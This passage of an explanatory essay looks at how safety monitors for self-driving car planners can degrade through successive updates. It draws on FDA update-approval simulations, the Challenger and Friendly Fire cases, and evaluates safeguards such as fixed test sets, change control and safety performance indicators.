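The set of test hazards has to stay the same so that engineers can compare the old and new monitors hazard by hazard. It also has to be independent, because engineers who choose the hazards or tune the monitor on them can pass the test without improving the monitor. With 1,000 hazards, engineers would easily detect a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 5%, since the monitor would miss about 50 instead of 10.

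A fixed set also goes out of date, because the hazards an old planner produced may be easier to catch than those a new one produces, as in the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues. The company therefore needs a second set, newly collected with the current planner, to check whether the miss rate in the safety case is still true. It still needs the fixed set to check whether the monitor has changed.

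Uber's one-second braking delay would probably have failed on the second question, since the NTSB found the company's risk assessment inadequate.

### How small changes add up

The test can fail if the company always compares a new version with the previous one. Suppose each update raises the miss rate by a tenth, from 1% to 1.1%, then to 1.21%, until it reaches 5% after 17 updates. A test on 1,000 hazards has a 37% chance of showing no extra misses after the first update, so an honest reviewer could easily approve that update. Comparing the 17th update with the original version would clearly show the fivefold increase.

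*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated this kind of decline. The US Food and Drug Administration was considering letting companies update diagnostic software under rules agreed in advance, without a new review each time. The researchers measured the share of sick patients the software detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared, which correspond to a monitor's missed hazards and false interventions. An update passed if it was better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

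In one simulation, each software update made one measure 2.5 points worse and another 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Every two updates therefore left both measures 1.25 points worse. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version kept approving them, and the software ended up significantly worse on both measures. A policy that compared each update with every approved version limited the decline.

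Comparing updates only with the first version didn't work well either. In a second simulation, the software improved at first, then alternately got worse and better. The first version was soon so easy to beat that this policy performed much like approving everything. Comparing with the last version gave the best average accuracy in that simulation because its statistical test was less strict. Feng and colleagues designed the first simulation to cause a decline, so it shows that repeated approvals can cause a decline but not how often this happens. The population in their main simulations also stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) cautions that the statistical guarantees require this, but roads and planners both change.

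Organisations can drift in the same way without any statistics. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA came to treat damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets as an acceptable risk. The design didn't allow for any damage, but shuttles kept returning safely. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called NASA's acceptance of the damage the normalisation of deviance.

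A fleet can give the same false reassurance. If 1,000 cars each drive 300 hours a month with the planner at its original limit, the chance of a month without a harmful event is 97% when the monitor misses 1% and still 86% when it misses 5%. A manager who loosens the monitor and then sees a clean month has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the change raised the risk.

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook used the term "practical drift" for people's slow departure from the written rules. Each group adapts the rules to its own work, which causes no trouble until another group relies on the original ones. The perception team that added 0.4 seconds of confirmation made this kind of change. It solved the team's own problem, but the people responsible for the fallback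 still relied on the old response time.

Vaughan and Snook each studied a single disaster in hindsight, so their work explains how drift can happen, not how common it is.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Setting limits on both error rates in advance has the most direct support, though that support comes from simulations by Feng and colleagues. Their stricter policies controlled the decline without greatly reducing the number of good updates approved. For a monitor, this would mean setting a maximum miss rate and a maximum rate of false interventions before anyone sees the new version's results, and comparing that version with all earlier approved versions. The same policies may not work as well in a car company, where hazards are rarer and harder to label.

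Under change control, nobody can alter a threshold, an assumed braking limit or a confirmation time without reviewing the claims that depend on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a safety case state which changes require new validation. The retraining experiment by Terrosi and colleagues is good evidence that skipping this validation can be dangerous, but they didn't test whether a formal process makes companies carry it out.

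A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim in the safety case, with a limit that shows when the claim may be false. For example, an indicator might count how often the car gets closer than its minimum distance without an intervention. If there were 100 of these close calls for every harmful event, the fleet of 1,000 cars would have about three a month with a miss rate of 1% and 15 with a miss rate of 5%. That difference would show up within a month or two, long before a difference in crashes. But *CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors usually report only whether the system broke a limit, without a probability of failure, so engineers would have to convert these reports into probabilities themselves. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo describes checking its cars on the road against the metrics it used to approve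 them. The company's own description doesn't show whether these checks have ever caught a monitor getting worse.

Independent approval takes the decision away from the people who receive complaints about needless braking. The evidence for it is indirect. Accident investigators often find weak oversight, as they did at Uber, but this doesn't show how many bad changes a separate approver would have stopped. An approver who sees only how each update differs from the last version could still approve all 17 updates in the earlier example.

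Incident reporting has found false interventions before. Three reports of rear-end collisions were enough to start the Cruise investigation. Reporting is much worse at finding missed hazards, because a passenger who notices every needless stop may not notice that the car nearly hit a cyclist. To find such cases, a company would have to search its recordings for close calls in which the monitor did not intervene.
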